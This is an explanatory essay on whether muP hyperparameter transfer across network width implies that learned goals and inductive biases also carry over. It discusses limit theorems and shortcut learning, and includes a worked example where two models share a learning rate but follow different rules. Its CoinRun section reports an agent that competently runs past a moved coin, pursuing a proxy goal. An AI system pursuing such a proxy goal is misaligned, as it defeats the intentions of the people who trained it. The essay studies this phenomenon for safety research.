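# Does hyperparameter transfer across model scale imply that learned goals and inductive biases transfer too?

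## Learning rates, losses and learned goals: what could carry over from small models to large ones

In hyperparameter transfer, engineers find good training settings on a small neural network and copy them to a much larger one, which avoids tuning the large network directly. With the right scaling rules, the best learning rate, one of the most important settings, hardly changes as the network grows. AI safety researchers also experiment on small networks to learn about large ones, but they hope to carry over findings about which rule or goal a network learns when its training data fit several. The success with learning rates may be a reason to expect these findings to transfer too, but that depends on what exactly stays the same as a network grows.

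### Width, learning rate and parameterization

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit in a hidden layer, one between input and output, multiplies each number it receives from the units below by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The number of units in each layer is the network's width, n. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error, or loss, on a batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, and the loss grows out of control, or "diverges", if it is too large. Settings like the learning rate, which people choose before training starts, are called hyperparameters.

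A parameterization is a rule for how the initial weights, fixed multipliers and learning rates change with width. It doesn't set their values at any one width. For instance, it might require the variance of the initial weights to halve whenever the width doubles. The standard parameterization, which is the default in common software, does this in hidden layers and uses one learning rate throughout. The best learning rate under this parameterization changes with width. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained small image classifiers at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten (*Tensor Programs V*, 2022). The rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

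The drift comes from how the sum computed by a hidden unit grows with the number of its inputs, n. At the start of training, the unit's weights are random and as often negative as positive, so the n products of weights and inputs largely cancel, and their sum grows only like √n. Giving the weights a variance of 1/n, so that a typical weight is about 1/√n, therefore keeps the sum about the same size at any width. But the change that a training step makes to the weights depends on the same inputs the unit receives, so the n new products tend to have the same sign, and their sum grows like n. Under Adam, a widely used training algorithm, each weight moves by about the learning rate η, almost regardless of the size of its gradient, so one step shifts the unit's sum by roughly n times η. If the network is made sixteen times wider at the same learning rate, each step shifts every hidden unit's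 sum about sixteen times as much.

Dividing the learning rate by n fixes this for hidden layers but harms the embedding layer, which in a language model is a lookup table that turns each word into a list of n numbers. The embedding layer doesn't sum over the width, so a learning rate that shrinks with n would leave it almost untrained in a very wide model. Because no single learning rate suits both layers, Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterization, or muP, which has a separate rule for each type of layer. For a hidden layer under Adam, the initial variance and the learning rate are both proportional to 1/n. The table compares muP with the standard rule.

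| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, including word embeddings | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | constant | 1/n |

The best learning rate that stays constant across widths under muP is a base rate, which muP divides by the width where needed. If the same base rate is best at widths 256 and 4,096, the wider network's hidden weights take steps one sixteenth as large.

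muP keeps the typical size of the numbers inside a network, and the amount one training step changes them, consistent across network widths. Microsoft, where Yang and Hu did the work, infers that networks with similar training dynamics "likely also share similar optimal hyperparameters". The rule has no term for what the changes encode. It is also less clear than the derivation suggests why muP should keep the best learning rate the same over a long training run. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) traced most of muP's practical advantage to the embedding layer's learning rate alone.

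### The tuning recipe and its scope

*Tensor Programs V* tunes a large network by writing it in muP, searching for good settings on a smaller version, and using them on the large network with no further tuning. The largest test, a collaboration with OpenAI, used a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and a width of 4,096. Cutting the width to 256 left a small model of about 40 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained this small model 467 times with randomly drawn settings. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens of text each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 117 used 16 billion. About a hundred runs diverged. The best settings from the shorter and longer runs agreed well, so the team chose a base learning rate of 0.006 and trained the large model on 300 billion tokens. The compute for a run is roughly proportional to parameters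 times tokens, so the whole search used about 7 percent of the compute needed to train the large model once.

The large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, against 2.03 for a fresh run with GPT-3's original settings, and on most benchmark tasks it performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. It is unclear how much of the gap in loss came from better tuning, because the fresh run mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions and also used lower numerical precision. The difference between the two parameterizations was clearer in a test on BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. Settings transferred from a 13-million-parameter model under muP gave a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned published baseline. When the team copied settings across under standard scaling, training diverged.

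Under Yang and colleagues' narrow definition, a parameterization allows transfer, for a given measure of performance, if the best combination of settings converges as width goes to infinity. They use training loss as the measure throughout. They expect the loss on new data to behave the same way only where overfitting is not the main limit on performance, as in large-scale language-model training. They exclude regularization settings, chiefly dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (shrinking the weights a little at each step), because the right amount of regularization depends on how much data there is, and muP adjusts only for width. For the same reason, they warn that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning a model on a small dataset.

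Their theoretical argument also covers only width. They offer experiments for depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, but with exceptions. For example, the best scale for the initial weights did not transfer well across depth. Later work has shifted some of these limits without removing them. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and that engineers must adjust weight decay to extend it. Researchers still disagree about depth, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026). A proof now shows that the best learning rate converges in deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear function, but *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) still describes longer training runs as a major challenge.

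These results all concern how well a network performs. Yang and colleagues measured losses, translation quality and benchmark scores, and had no reason to investigate which of several rules that perform equally well a network had learned.

### CoinRun and the problem of ambiguous data

That question arises whenever the training data are ambiguous, meaning that two or more rules fit them equally well. The intended rule is the one the designers want. A proxy rule is another rule that agrees with it on all the training data. The two give different answers only on certain test cases, called conflict inputs.

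CoinRun, a simple platform video game, provides a well-known example of goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy that matched the intended goal in training. In the original game, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by reward. Because the coin was always at the end, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The team then tested the agent on levels with the coin at a random, reachable spot. The agent still avoided enemies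 and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only when it was in the way.

The raw success rate is a poor guide to what happened. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, which might look like a goal half learned. But a blind policy that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and when the team watched it play, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (They scored the test differently from Koch and colleagues, so the percentages do not carry over to the original experiment.)

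In a later version of the original study, Koch and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different proxies, although they were trained together on the same reward.

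The training levels did not favour one rule over the other, so the preference must have come from inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm makes training favour one rule that fits the data over another. Koch and colleagues suspect that "move right" won because it is such a simple pattern of action. They also tested a case where neither rule was simpler in this way. An agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It went for the star almost every time, so its training had favoured colour over shape, though nothing in the task required that.

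Better training data can settle which goal an agent learns. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 to 11 percent of CoinRun training levels, the agent ignored it less often at test time. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Inductive bias decides which goal is learned when the data fit more than one, and in CoinRun it takes fairly little data to remove that ambiguity. But designers can supply such data only if they have thought of the ambiguity.

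Here, "goal" means the rule that a model's behaviour follows on conflict inputs. Koch and colleagues use the word in much the same way, saying that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. Neither definition implies that the network explicitly represents the goal or wants it.

The CoinRun study reports one network design and one learning rate, so it offers no evidence on how the outcome depends on size. Koch and colleagues conjecture that a larger model may be less prone to goal misgeneralization when the true reward is hard to predict, because it can model that reward better. If they are right, a small model could fail in a way that a large one would not.

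### Four things that might stay the same

Suppose a laboratory has trained CoinRun agents at width 256, with the coin always at the end of the level, and plans to train one at width 4,096. At least four things might carry over from the smaller agents to the larger one, and they are easy to confuse.

At each width, the best learning rate is a single number, the one that gives the lowest loss after training. muP is meant to keep that number the same as width changes.

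The aggregate loss is the error averaged over many examples. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent measure is average reward. Stability here means that the loss follows a curve that engineers can fit on small models and extend to larger ones, so the loss can still fall as models grow. Kalra and Barkeshli, for instance, model the best loss at width n as a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of n.

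Two image classifiers can each label 95% of pictures correctly but miss different ones, so equal accuracy doesn't imply equal outputs on individual inputs. A network has pointwise convergence if its output on every input approaches a fixed value as width grows. Theory establishes this for muP under certain conditions, but in practice the learned function converges more slowly than the best learning rate does. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the tuning recipe is useful only because of this gap. The small model has to be wide enough that its best settings match the large model's, but it must still compute a noticeably different function, or the large model would add nothing. Yang and colleagues found that such widths exist but left open why.

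Finally, rule preference is the share of training runs, differing only in their random seed, that follow a given rule on conflict inputs. Suppose nine out of ten narrow agents run past a moved coin, but only five out of ten wide ones do. Rule preference has then changed with width. The best learning rate and the average training reward could still be identical at both widths, because running right and getting the coin earn the same reward in training. To detect the change, the laboratory would have to train several agents at each width and test them on levels with the coin moved.

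Tuning a small model with muP gives an engineer a learning rate that should also be near-optimal for the large one, and perhaps a forecast of the large model's loss. The question is whether either result is evidence about the rule the large model will follow when the coin is moved.

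## The view that small networks approximate large ones, including in what they learn

The argument that learned goals and inductive biases transfer starts from the claim that a muP network's outputs converge as it gets wider. If they do, any two sufficiently wide networks with the same training give nearly the same output on any input, including a CoinRun level with the coin moved. So if an agent of width 256 runs past the coin, and 256 is wide enough, an agent of width 4,096 will run past it too. On this view, a small network approximates a large one, and the approximation improves with width.

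The argument rests on the claim that a network's outputs approach a limit as it widens, not on the stability of the best learning rate. If the outputs approach a limit at every learning rate, so does the loss, and normally so does the learning rate that gives the lowest loss. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), theorists had conjectured that hyperparameters transfer mainly because of how μP networks learn features in the limit. But a stable best learning rate doesn't imply that the outputs are stable, because very different functions can share a best learning rate. For example, a network with two equally predictive features could switch from one to the other as it widens while the best learning rate stays the same. Learning-rate transfer is therefore at most a weak hint that a network is near its limit, since the best learning rate settles well before the outputs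 do.

### The limit theorem

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that the outputs do settle. Choose a sequence of training examples, a loss function, a base learning rate, a number of steps t and an input x. Then train muP networks of increasing width n on that sequence, in that order, each from random initial weights. If f_t(x) is a network's output on x after t steps, then with probability 1

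f_t(x) → f*_t(x) as n → ∞,

where f*_t(x) is a fixed number. It depends on the choices just listed, but not on the particular initial weights that a network happened to draw. Yang and Hu work through fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers and treat greater depths in an appendix. The nonlinear function has to meet a mild smoothness condition.

The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer. Under muP, the output is an average over the n hidden units, and each unit contributes its activation times a rescaled output weight. Before training, these contributions are independent and random with mean zero, so every very wide network starts with an output close to zero on every input. These networks therefore make almost the same error on the first example and get almost the same correction. The change in a unit's weights depends only on its own starting weights and this shared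 correction. After the step, the units still behave like independent draws from one distribution, though a different one from before, so the output again approaches a fixed number as width grows. The same reasoning applies to each later step up to t. A second hidden layer adds correlations between units, which make the proof much harder but don't change the conclusion.

Yang and Hu's formula for networks without a nonlinear function can be worked out by hand in a simple case. Suppose such a network has one hidden layer and takes one training step, with learning rate 1 and half the squared error as its loss, on a single example with input 1 and target output 1. Each unit has an input weight u and a rescaled output weight v, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The step adds roughly v to u and u to v, so the unit now multiplies the input by (u + v)². The mean of (u + v)² is 2, so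 an infinitely wide network doubles its input, overshooting the target because the learning rate is too high for this problem. At input 3, which is not in the training data, the infinitely wide network outputs 6. A network of width 256 typically misses this value by about 0.4, and one of width 4,096 by about 0.1.

As this example suggests, x doesn't have to resemble the training data. The theorem holds for conflict inputs as well as ordinary ones, which makes it useful to the optimist. Since the limit doesn't depend on the initial weights, nearly all sufficiently wide runs with the same data order must follow the same rule on a given conflict input, unless the limit is a near-tie between the rules. If nine out of ten narrow agents run past the coin, the share among very wide agents should approach either all or none. So even the optimist shouldn't expect the percentage to carry over. The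 rule that wins among narrow agents might also win among wide ones, but only if the narrow agents are already close enough to the limit. Seeds that also shuffle the training data could still lead to different rules, because the limit depends on the order of the examples.

muP helps the optimist in another way too, by removing one known cause of change with width. Yang and Hu showed that under the standard parameterization, a learning rate small enough to keep very wide networks stable also stops them from learning features. Their hidden units' responses to any given input stay almost as they were at the start, and training only changes how the network combines them. Widening a standard network in this way gradually changes the kind of learning it does, which could easily change the rule it prefers. Under muP, every layer keeps learning features at any width.

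The original theorem covers plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) extends the result to Adam and similar algorithms, and the limit again doesn't depend on the initial weights. The paper also gives the limit for practically every architecture in use, including transformers, the design behind current language models.

### What the theorem holds fixed

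In these results, width goes to infinity while depth, data and the number of training steps stay fixed. Laboratories usually increase all of these when they build a larger model. Even in the GPT-3 test of muP, the large model trained on far more text than the small ones, so the theorem does not cover the comparison between them.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. It guarantees that the output for each input stays close to the limit beyond some width, but that width can differ between inputs. The theorem would still hold if networks agreed on ordinary levels at width 256 but on levels with a moved coin only at width 100,000. Yang and Hu mention that a version with explicit rates is possible and would let training time grow with width, but they do not supply one.

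Researchers also can't simply compute the limit and check which rule it follows, because for most networks with a nonlinear activation function, the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of training steps. When Yang and Hu compared their formulas with real networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, they could calculate the nonlinear cases for only a few steps. The formulas matched the real networks, although networks with a quadratic activation function approached the limit more slowly than linear ones.

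It is natural to assume a fixed order of examples when a model learns from a dataset, but less so in CoinRun, where an agent's actions determine what it sees next. If a narrow and a wide agent act differently even once, their training data start to differ. Yang and Hu expect their method to extend to reinforcement learning, but their paper does not cover that extension.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

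*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) names a further assumption, the Discretization Hypothesis, which is that most practical neural networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large models. The analogy is with numerical simulation. A physicist simulating a flowing liquid calculates its motion at a finite grid of points, and a finer grid brings the result closer to the continuous flow. In a neural network, width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid.

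Simon and colleagues present this view as a heuristic that many theorists share but nobody has yet made precise or proved. If it is right, finite size typically makes a network perform worse and helps only by saving data, time, memory and computing power. They say that evidence of a general benefit from finite size that no other method can provide would refute the hypothesis.

That test measures performance, so it has limited value for the question of goals. Suppose narrow and wide CoinRun agents earn the same reward in training, but when the coin is moved, the narrow ones run past it and the wide ones collect it. The narrow agents would then approximate the wide ones poorly in the respect that matters most here. But the result wouldn't refute the hypothesis by that test, because being small wouldn't have improved the narrow agents' performance.

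There is more than one way to take a network's depth to infinity, and the outcome depends on how strongly each layer's contribution shrinks as layers are added. Simon and colleagues cite work in which the two main choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions. They also think that a theory of how companies now scale up, using more data for larger models, will probably need limits in which data and model size grow together. A small model could therefore approximate an infinitely wide network well but not the larger model that a company plans to build.

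### Evidence that different networks learn alike

Supporters of this view can also cite evidence that networks of quite different designs learn similar things, which Simon and colleagues collect under the heading of universality. If a network's design has little effect on what it learns, its width may have even less.

Some of the evidence from comparing architectures concerns only average performance. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, do about as well on vision tasks as transformers when both get the same computing power, data and training recipe. A study of diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, is more relevant because it compared individual outputs. Given the same noise, a transformer and a convolutional design called a U-Net produced nearly identical pictures. Many different functions fit a finite set of training images, so this match suggests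 that the two designs share an inductive bias as well as a level of performance. Simon and colleagues interpret the result this way.

The largest body of evidence is about internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside a network. Researchers have found similar representations across networks with different seeds, widths, architectures and training tasks, and even between vision and language models. The similarity increases with size and performance. This supports the view that large models will resemble each other, but gives less support to using small models as stand-ins, since it suggests that small models are the least typical.

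Simon and colleagues caution that there is no single way to compare two sets of high-dimensional patterns, and that recent work shows the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. They list the extent of the convergence and the range of settings in which it occurs among the field's open problems. The measure could matter a great deal when comparing which rules two networks have learned. Two agents might represent coins and walls in much the same way and differ only in how much weight their final layers give to each. A measure that averages over all the patterns in a network could easily miss that difference.

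### How wide is wide enough

Under muP, a network's predictions should fluctuate around their infinite-width limits by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width, according to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025). Making a network sixteen times wider would then cut the typical fluctuation to a quarter. In the paper's muP experiments, the effects of finite width were negligible. But according to the paper, a network's internal statistics can differ significantly from the infinite-width prediction when its width is comparable to the number of training examples. The width of a practical model is usually far smaller than its number of training examples.

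*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) directly measures how close finite networks are to their infinite-width limits, using widths from 64 to 65,536 and 100 seeds. After 2, 5 and 10 training steps, muP networks were closer to their limit than networks under two other parameterizations were to theirs, and they approached it faster as width increased. The distance varied a lot between seeds. The runs were very short and used random data with nothing to learn, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models.

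*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) argues informally that, for networks with one hidden layer, muP should bring the trained weights of networks of different widths close together under a suitable measure of distance. Under standard scaling, the weights are already far apart before training begins.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the main test on realistic tasks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained muP networks of many widths on images and text and compared them throughout training. In the main experiments, the networks rarely or never saw the same data twice, so memorization didn't affect the comparison. For images, they used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and measured its width in channels per layer. For text, they trained four-layer transformers to fill in hidden words. The table shows roughly how wide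 the networks had to be for their loss curves to stop changing with width.

| Data | Network | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18 | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | four passes, with heavy random alteration of the images | about 512 |
| WikiText-103, Wikipedia articles | four-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

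Matching loss curves would show only that the aggregate loss is stable, so Vyas and colleagues also looked at single test points. For a held-out image or a hidden word, they tracked the network's logit for the correct answer, the raw score that it converts into a probability. In the widest networks, this logit followed almost the same path during training. Across many test points, the average distance from the widest network's logits shrank steadily as width increased, as did the distance between each width and the next. The internal representations also converged, including the attention matrices that control how a transformer combines information from different words.

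This is good evidence for pointwise convergence, and it goes well beyond what a stable learning rate could show, but it has two weaknesses. First, Vyas and colleagues could not compute the infinite-width network for these tasks, so they used the widest network they had trained instead. Second, the widths in the table come from the loss curves. Scores on single test points also get closer as networks widen, but the team does not report the width at which those scores match, which could be larger than the widths in the table.

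Convergence at these widths also depends on muP. When the team trained small image classifiers under a different parameterization, in which very wide networks stop learning features, wider networks learned more slowly and did worse. These networks also approach a limit, but only at much greater widths.

Matching a large model's outputs, as this view requires, can take a far wider network than tuning hyperparameters does. A width of 256 was enough for tuning in the GPT-3 test. In the WikiText-103 experiment, networks needed a width of about 4,000 before even their losses stopped changing as width increased, and that was after one pass through roughly 100 million words, a tiny amount by the standards of large language models.

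### Where the agreement breaks down

The networks in these experiments matched best early in training. On ImageNet and the text tasks, a narrow network followed the same loss curve as wider ones at first and then fell behind, and the wider the network was, the later this happened. Vyas and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained larger transformers on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Small errors due to finite width build up over time, so networks need to be wider to match over longer training. The 4,000 in the table therefore isn't a general threshold for language models.

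Late in training, the loss at width n closely followed Cn^(−β) + D, where C, β and D are constants fitted to the data. This supports the idea that the networks approach a limit as width grows, with D as the limiting loss. But β varied between tasks and was far from 1, the value that theory predicts when finite width adds only a small correction to the infinite network. This suggests that a narrow network trained for a long time differs from the limit by more than slight noise.

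Vyas and colleagues split the remaining error into two parts. One is the variance between seeds, which falls as 1/n, consistent with the 1/√n above because variance is the square of a typical fluctuation. Averaging the outputs of several networks with different seeds removes this variance, and in their ImageNet experiments most of the gain came from the first three networks. The other part, which they call the "bias of narrower width", is the error that remains after averaging. At narrow widths this bias was much larger than the variance, and it was larger still on harder tasks. A single wide network did better than the averaged output of several narrow ones.

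For anyone who studies goals in small models, the bias is the more serious problem. A laboratory could train a hundred CoinRun agents at width 256 and measure precisely how many run past the coin, but the result would only show how agents of that width behave. More seeds would not correct a systematic difference between narrow and wide agents, and Vyas and colleagues found that the difference between widths was mostly systematic in their experiments. On ImageNet, variation between seeds contributed almost nothing to the gap between widths in the scores for single images.

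Vyas and colleagues' explanation for the bias is also relevant to which rule a network learns. They studied a simplified setting in which training splits the target function into independent patterns, and the network learns each at its own speed. The speeds were about the same at every width, but patterns that are slow to learn made up more of the target in narrower networks. An analysis of ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m gave a similar result. The team uses these results to explain why narrow networks have higher losses. But when two rules fit the same data, a network may well end up with the one it learns faster, and a change in what is quick to learn is a change in inductive bias. If the change favours one rule over the other, narrow and wide networks could learn different rules.

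Repeated data weaken the agreement further. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the training loss no longer converged as width increased, even for the widest networks they tried, though the differences on new images still shrank almost to zero. When they used 50,000 images and gave half of them noisy labels, networks of different widths differed substantially on new images too, and some groups of narrow networks did better than groups of wide ones. With repeated ImageNet data, the loss curves of different widths separated sharply after about five passes. CoinRun training also repeats its data, since the agent in the original experiment went through the same levels many times, taking an average of 2,000 steps per level.

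The success of narrow networks on noisy labels probably does not refute the Discretization Hypothesis. Vyas and colleagues suspect that narrowness helps only when data repeat. Engineers also have other ways to stop a network from memorizing bad labels, such as ending training earlier.

### From matching outputs to matching goals

Vyas and colleagues tested their networks on held-out images and text of the same kind as the training data, and tracked the score for the correct answer. Training pushes every network towards that answer, so some of the agreement comes from the data. Training gives no such push on a conflict input, so narrow and wide agents will agree there only if they share an inductive bias. The limit theorem implies that they will agree once both are wide enough, provided only width changes, but neither the theorem nor these experiments show how wide that is.

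The claim that networks with the same outputs on ordinary test data also have the same goals is therefore an inference. Yang, Hu and Littwin write about the mathematics of training, and Vyas and colleagues about losses, outputs and representations. Neither group makes this inference or discusses goals or safety. Vyas and colleagues do suggest that their results matter for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, because they expect many internal phenomena to look alike in all sufficiently wide networks.

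Simon and colleagues are the exception. They name safety as one of three reasons to want a theory of deep learning, arguing that powerful systems are hard to regulate or oversee when nobody can describe them clearly. They mention goals only when they compare ways of studying a network to physics, biology and psychology. Their theory corresponds to physics, and interpretability to biology. Psychology covers a model's goals, capabilities and personality, and they describe it as the level farthest from their theory.

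## The view that a stable learning rate leaves the learned goal open

The opposing view is that a stable best learning rate gives no information about which goal a network has learned. The best learning rate is only the one that minimizes the training loss, which is a single average. Many functions share the same best learning rate and the same loss, so two networks can match on both and still give opposite answers on an input where the possible goals conflict.

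An exact formula shows how little the best learning rate depends on. For deep linear networks under plain gradient descent, Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, calculated the value that it approaches after one training step as the network widens:

η_∞ = (m / L) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖²

Here m is the number of training examples, L is the number of trained layers, y is the list of training labels, and K is a table of similarities (scaled inner products) between the training inputs. No other input appears in the formula. Two training sets with the same labels and the same K therefore give the same best learning rate, even if networks trained on them disagree about conflict inputs.

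Two networks could also share a good learning rate without having much else in common, because a wide range of learning rates may work nearly as well as the best one. When Hayou trained nonlinear networks with Adam, the range of learning rates that came close to the lowest loss widened as training went on. Hayou suggests that in a long enough run, only the order of magnitude may matter.

### A worked example

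A model with only two weights is enough to show that the learning rate and the loss don't determine the rule. Each training example has a correct label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features, s and p. The intended rule is to follow s, and the proxy rule is to follow p. In CoinRun terms, s would be the move that leads to the coin, and p the move that leads to the end of the level. In training, s and p both always equal y. The model's output is

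f = a_s·u·s + a_p·v·p

where u and v are weights that start at zero and change in training. The gains a_s and a_p are fixed numbers that set how strongly each feature comes through. The loss on an example is ½(1 − yf)², so the model fits perfectly when yf = 1.

Because s and p equal y, and y² = 1, every training example gives yf = a_s·u + a_p·v. Write e for the error, 1 − yf. One step of gradient descent adds η·a_s·e to u and η·a_p·e to v. Multiplying each change by its gain shows that yf rises by η(a_s² + a_p²)e, so each step multiplies the error by

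1 − η(a_s² + a_p²).

The speed of learning depends only on the sum of the squared gains. The model's relative reliance on the two features depends on the ratio of the squared gains, because a_s·u and a_p·v grow in proportion to a_s² and a_p². The table compares a small and a large model whose squared gains are swapped.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| a_s² (intended feature) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
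| a_p² (proxy feature) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best learning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training loss after t steps | ½(1 − 2η)^(2t) | ½(1 − 2η)^(2t) |
| Final contribution of s, a_s·u | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Final contribution of p, a_p·v | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Output on the conflict input s = +1, p = −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, both models fit the data perfectly in one step. At 0.1, both have a loss of about 0.0058 after ten steps, and above 1, both diverge. Their loss curves are identical at every learning rate, so tuning the learning rate would not distinguish them. But on the conflict input, the small model's output has the sign given by the proxy, while the large model's has the sign given by the intended feature. Changing the random seed would not affect these results, since both weights start at zero and every training example gives the same update.

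Ordinary held-out data wouldn't expose the difference either. As long as s and p agree, the two models give the same output on every input, so they would pass even the pointwise comparison that Vyas and colleagues made on held-out images. Measuring the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, wouldn't help, because it equals the sum of the squared gains, which is 2 in both models.

The example proves that models can have exactly the same best learning rate and loss but follow different rules. It doesn't show that gains shift as networks grow, because the gains here were chosen by hand. Where the limit theorem for muP applies, a network's outputs converge as it widens, so its preference between s and p can't keep switching.

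The same thing can happen in a real muP network. Suppose a deep linear network receives inputs with two coordinates, a_s·s and a_p·p. In the infinite-width limit, Hayou's formulas give a best learning rate of 1/L for the first step, whichever feature has the larger gain. After that step, the network fits the training data perfectly and outputs −0.5 or +0.5 on the conflict input, as in the table. But the gains here come from how the data are encoded, so widening the network doesn't change them, and wide networks of different widths would learn the same rule. The rule would change with size only if the network itself strengthened or weakened features by different amounts at different sizes.

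### Where the strength of a feature comes from

Research on shortcut learning has found several counterparts to the gains. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures where two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. One feature was always much easier to read from the trained network's internal activity than the other, and sometimes the weaker feature was harder to read than before training. The networks favoured shape over texture and colour over shape, as the maze agent did when it chose the yellow star over the red gem. Untrained networks already showed the same ranking, so the architecture and the images seem to fix at least part of a feature's strength before learning begins.

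Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the strength directly. They generated data from two noisy features and multiplied each by an "amplification" factor before combining them into the input, much as the gains do. When both features predicted the label 90 percent of the time, nonlinear networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it predicted the label less reliably than the other feature.

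Their linear networks showed little of this bias, unlike the linear model in the worked example, because the data differ. Their features were noisy and only partly correlated, so there was one best linear combination, and amplifying a feature didn't change it. In the worked example, the features are identical in training, so infinitely many combinations fit perfectly and the gains determine which one the model learns.

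The most relevant result on scale concerns depth. Hermann and colleagues made one feature 64 times as strong as the other but slightly less reliable. The stronger feature predicted the label 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the weaker one. With the dataset held fixed, deeper networks relied more on the stronger feature, so making a network larger by adding depth can change how it weighs competing features. This doesn't contradict the limit theorem, which holds depth fixed.

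Other sources of strength would probably carry over from small models. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on clustered data, where a shortcut marks the large clusters and the exceptions form small ones. They calculated that a network learns the features of large clusters faster and gives them more weight at the end of training. Suppose one cluster holds 45 percent of the data and another holds 5 percent. Their centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to those of any other clusters. If the variance within every cluster is 0.5, the paper's formula gives final weights of about 0.47 and 0.09. With no variance within clusters, both weights would be 1.

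Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a nonlinear network they trained on bird photographs, 95 percent of which showed waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. The features the network learned fastest concentrated on the background. A shortcut of this kind is strong because it appears often in the data, so small and large models trained on the same photographs would both encounter it. This gives the optimists some support, but it doesn't guarantee that both models respond to the shortcut equally.

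### muP and safety research

Some people who follow this theory for its bearing on AI safety have doubted that muP matters much for safety. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, one contributor assessed Simon and colleagues' case for a scientific theory of deep learning in *Quick Paper Review*. The reviewer thought the theory lacked practical results, with the notable exception of scaling rules such as muP, but that engineers could also find such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. The reviewer also thought the theory offered no hope of understanding the algorithms that a particular network learns.

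In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, written a few days later, the same contributor took back part of the criticism. After reading more of the work that led to muP, the contributor concluded that this research tradition had made predictions that held up in practice. But the contributor still thought that a theory explaining "what particular features get learned" was far from established.

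A reader then commented that muP was interesting and might be useful for training networks, but did not seem likely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. The reader thought muP only solves for the values that keep a network's activations stable in size. The contributor agreed that "muP by itself is not relevant to safety", except that it gives researchers a reason not to base their toy model of a network on the neural tangent kernel, a limit in which very wide networks stop learning features. The contributor doubted that many researchers were doing that anyway, and had brought up muP only to show that deep learning theory can produce something useful.

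These are short forum comments, and neither person discusses what determines which rule a network learns when several fit the same data. The reader also left open whether Tensor Programs, the mathematics behind muP, might matter more for safety than muP itself. The optimists rely on Tensor Programs, since the limit theorem comes from it. The exception also matters more for learned goals than the exchange suggests, because a limit without feature learning would be a poor guide to how networks come to learn one rule rather than another.

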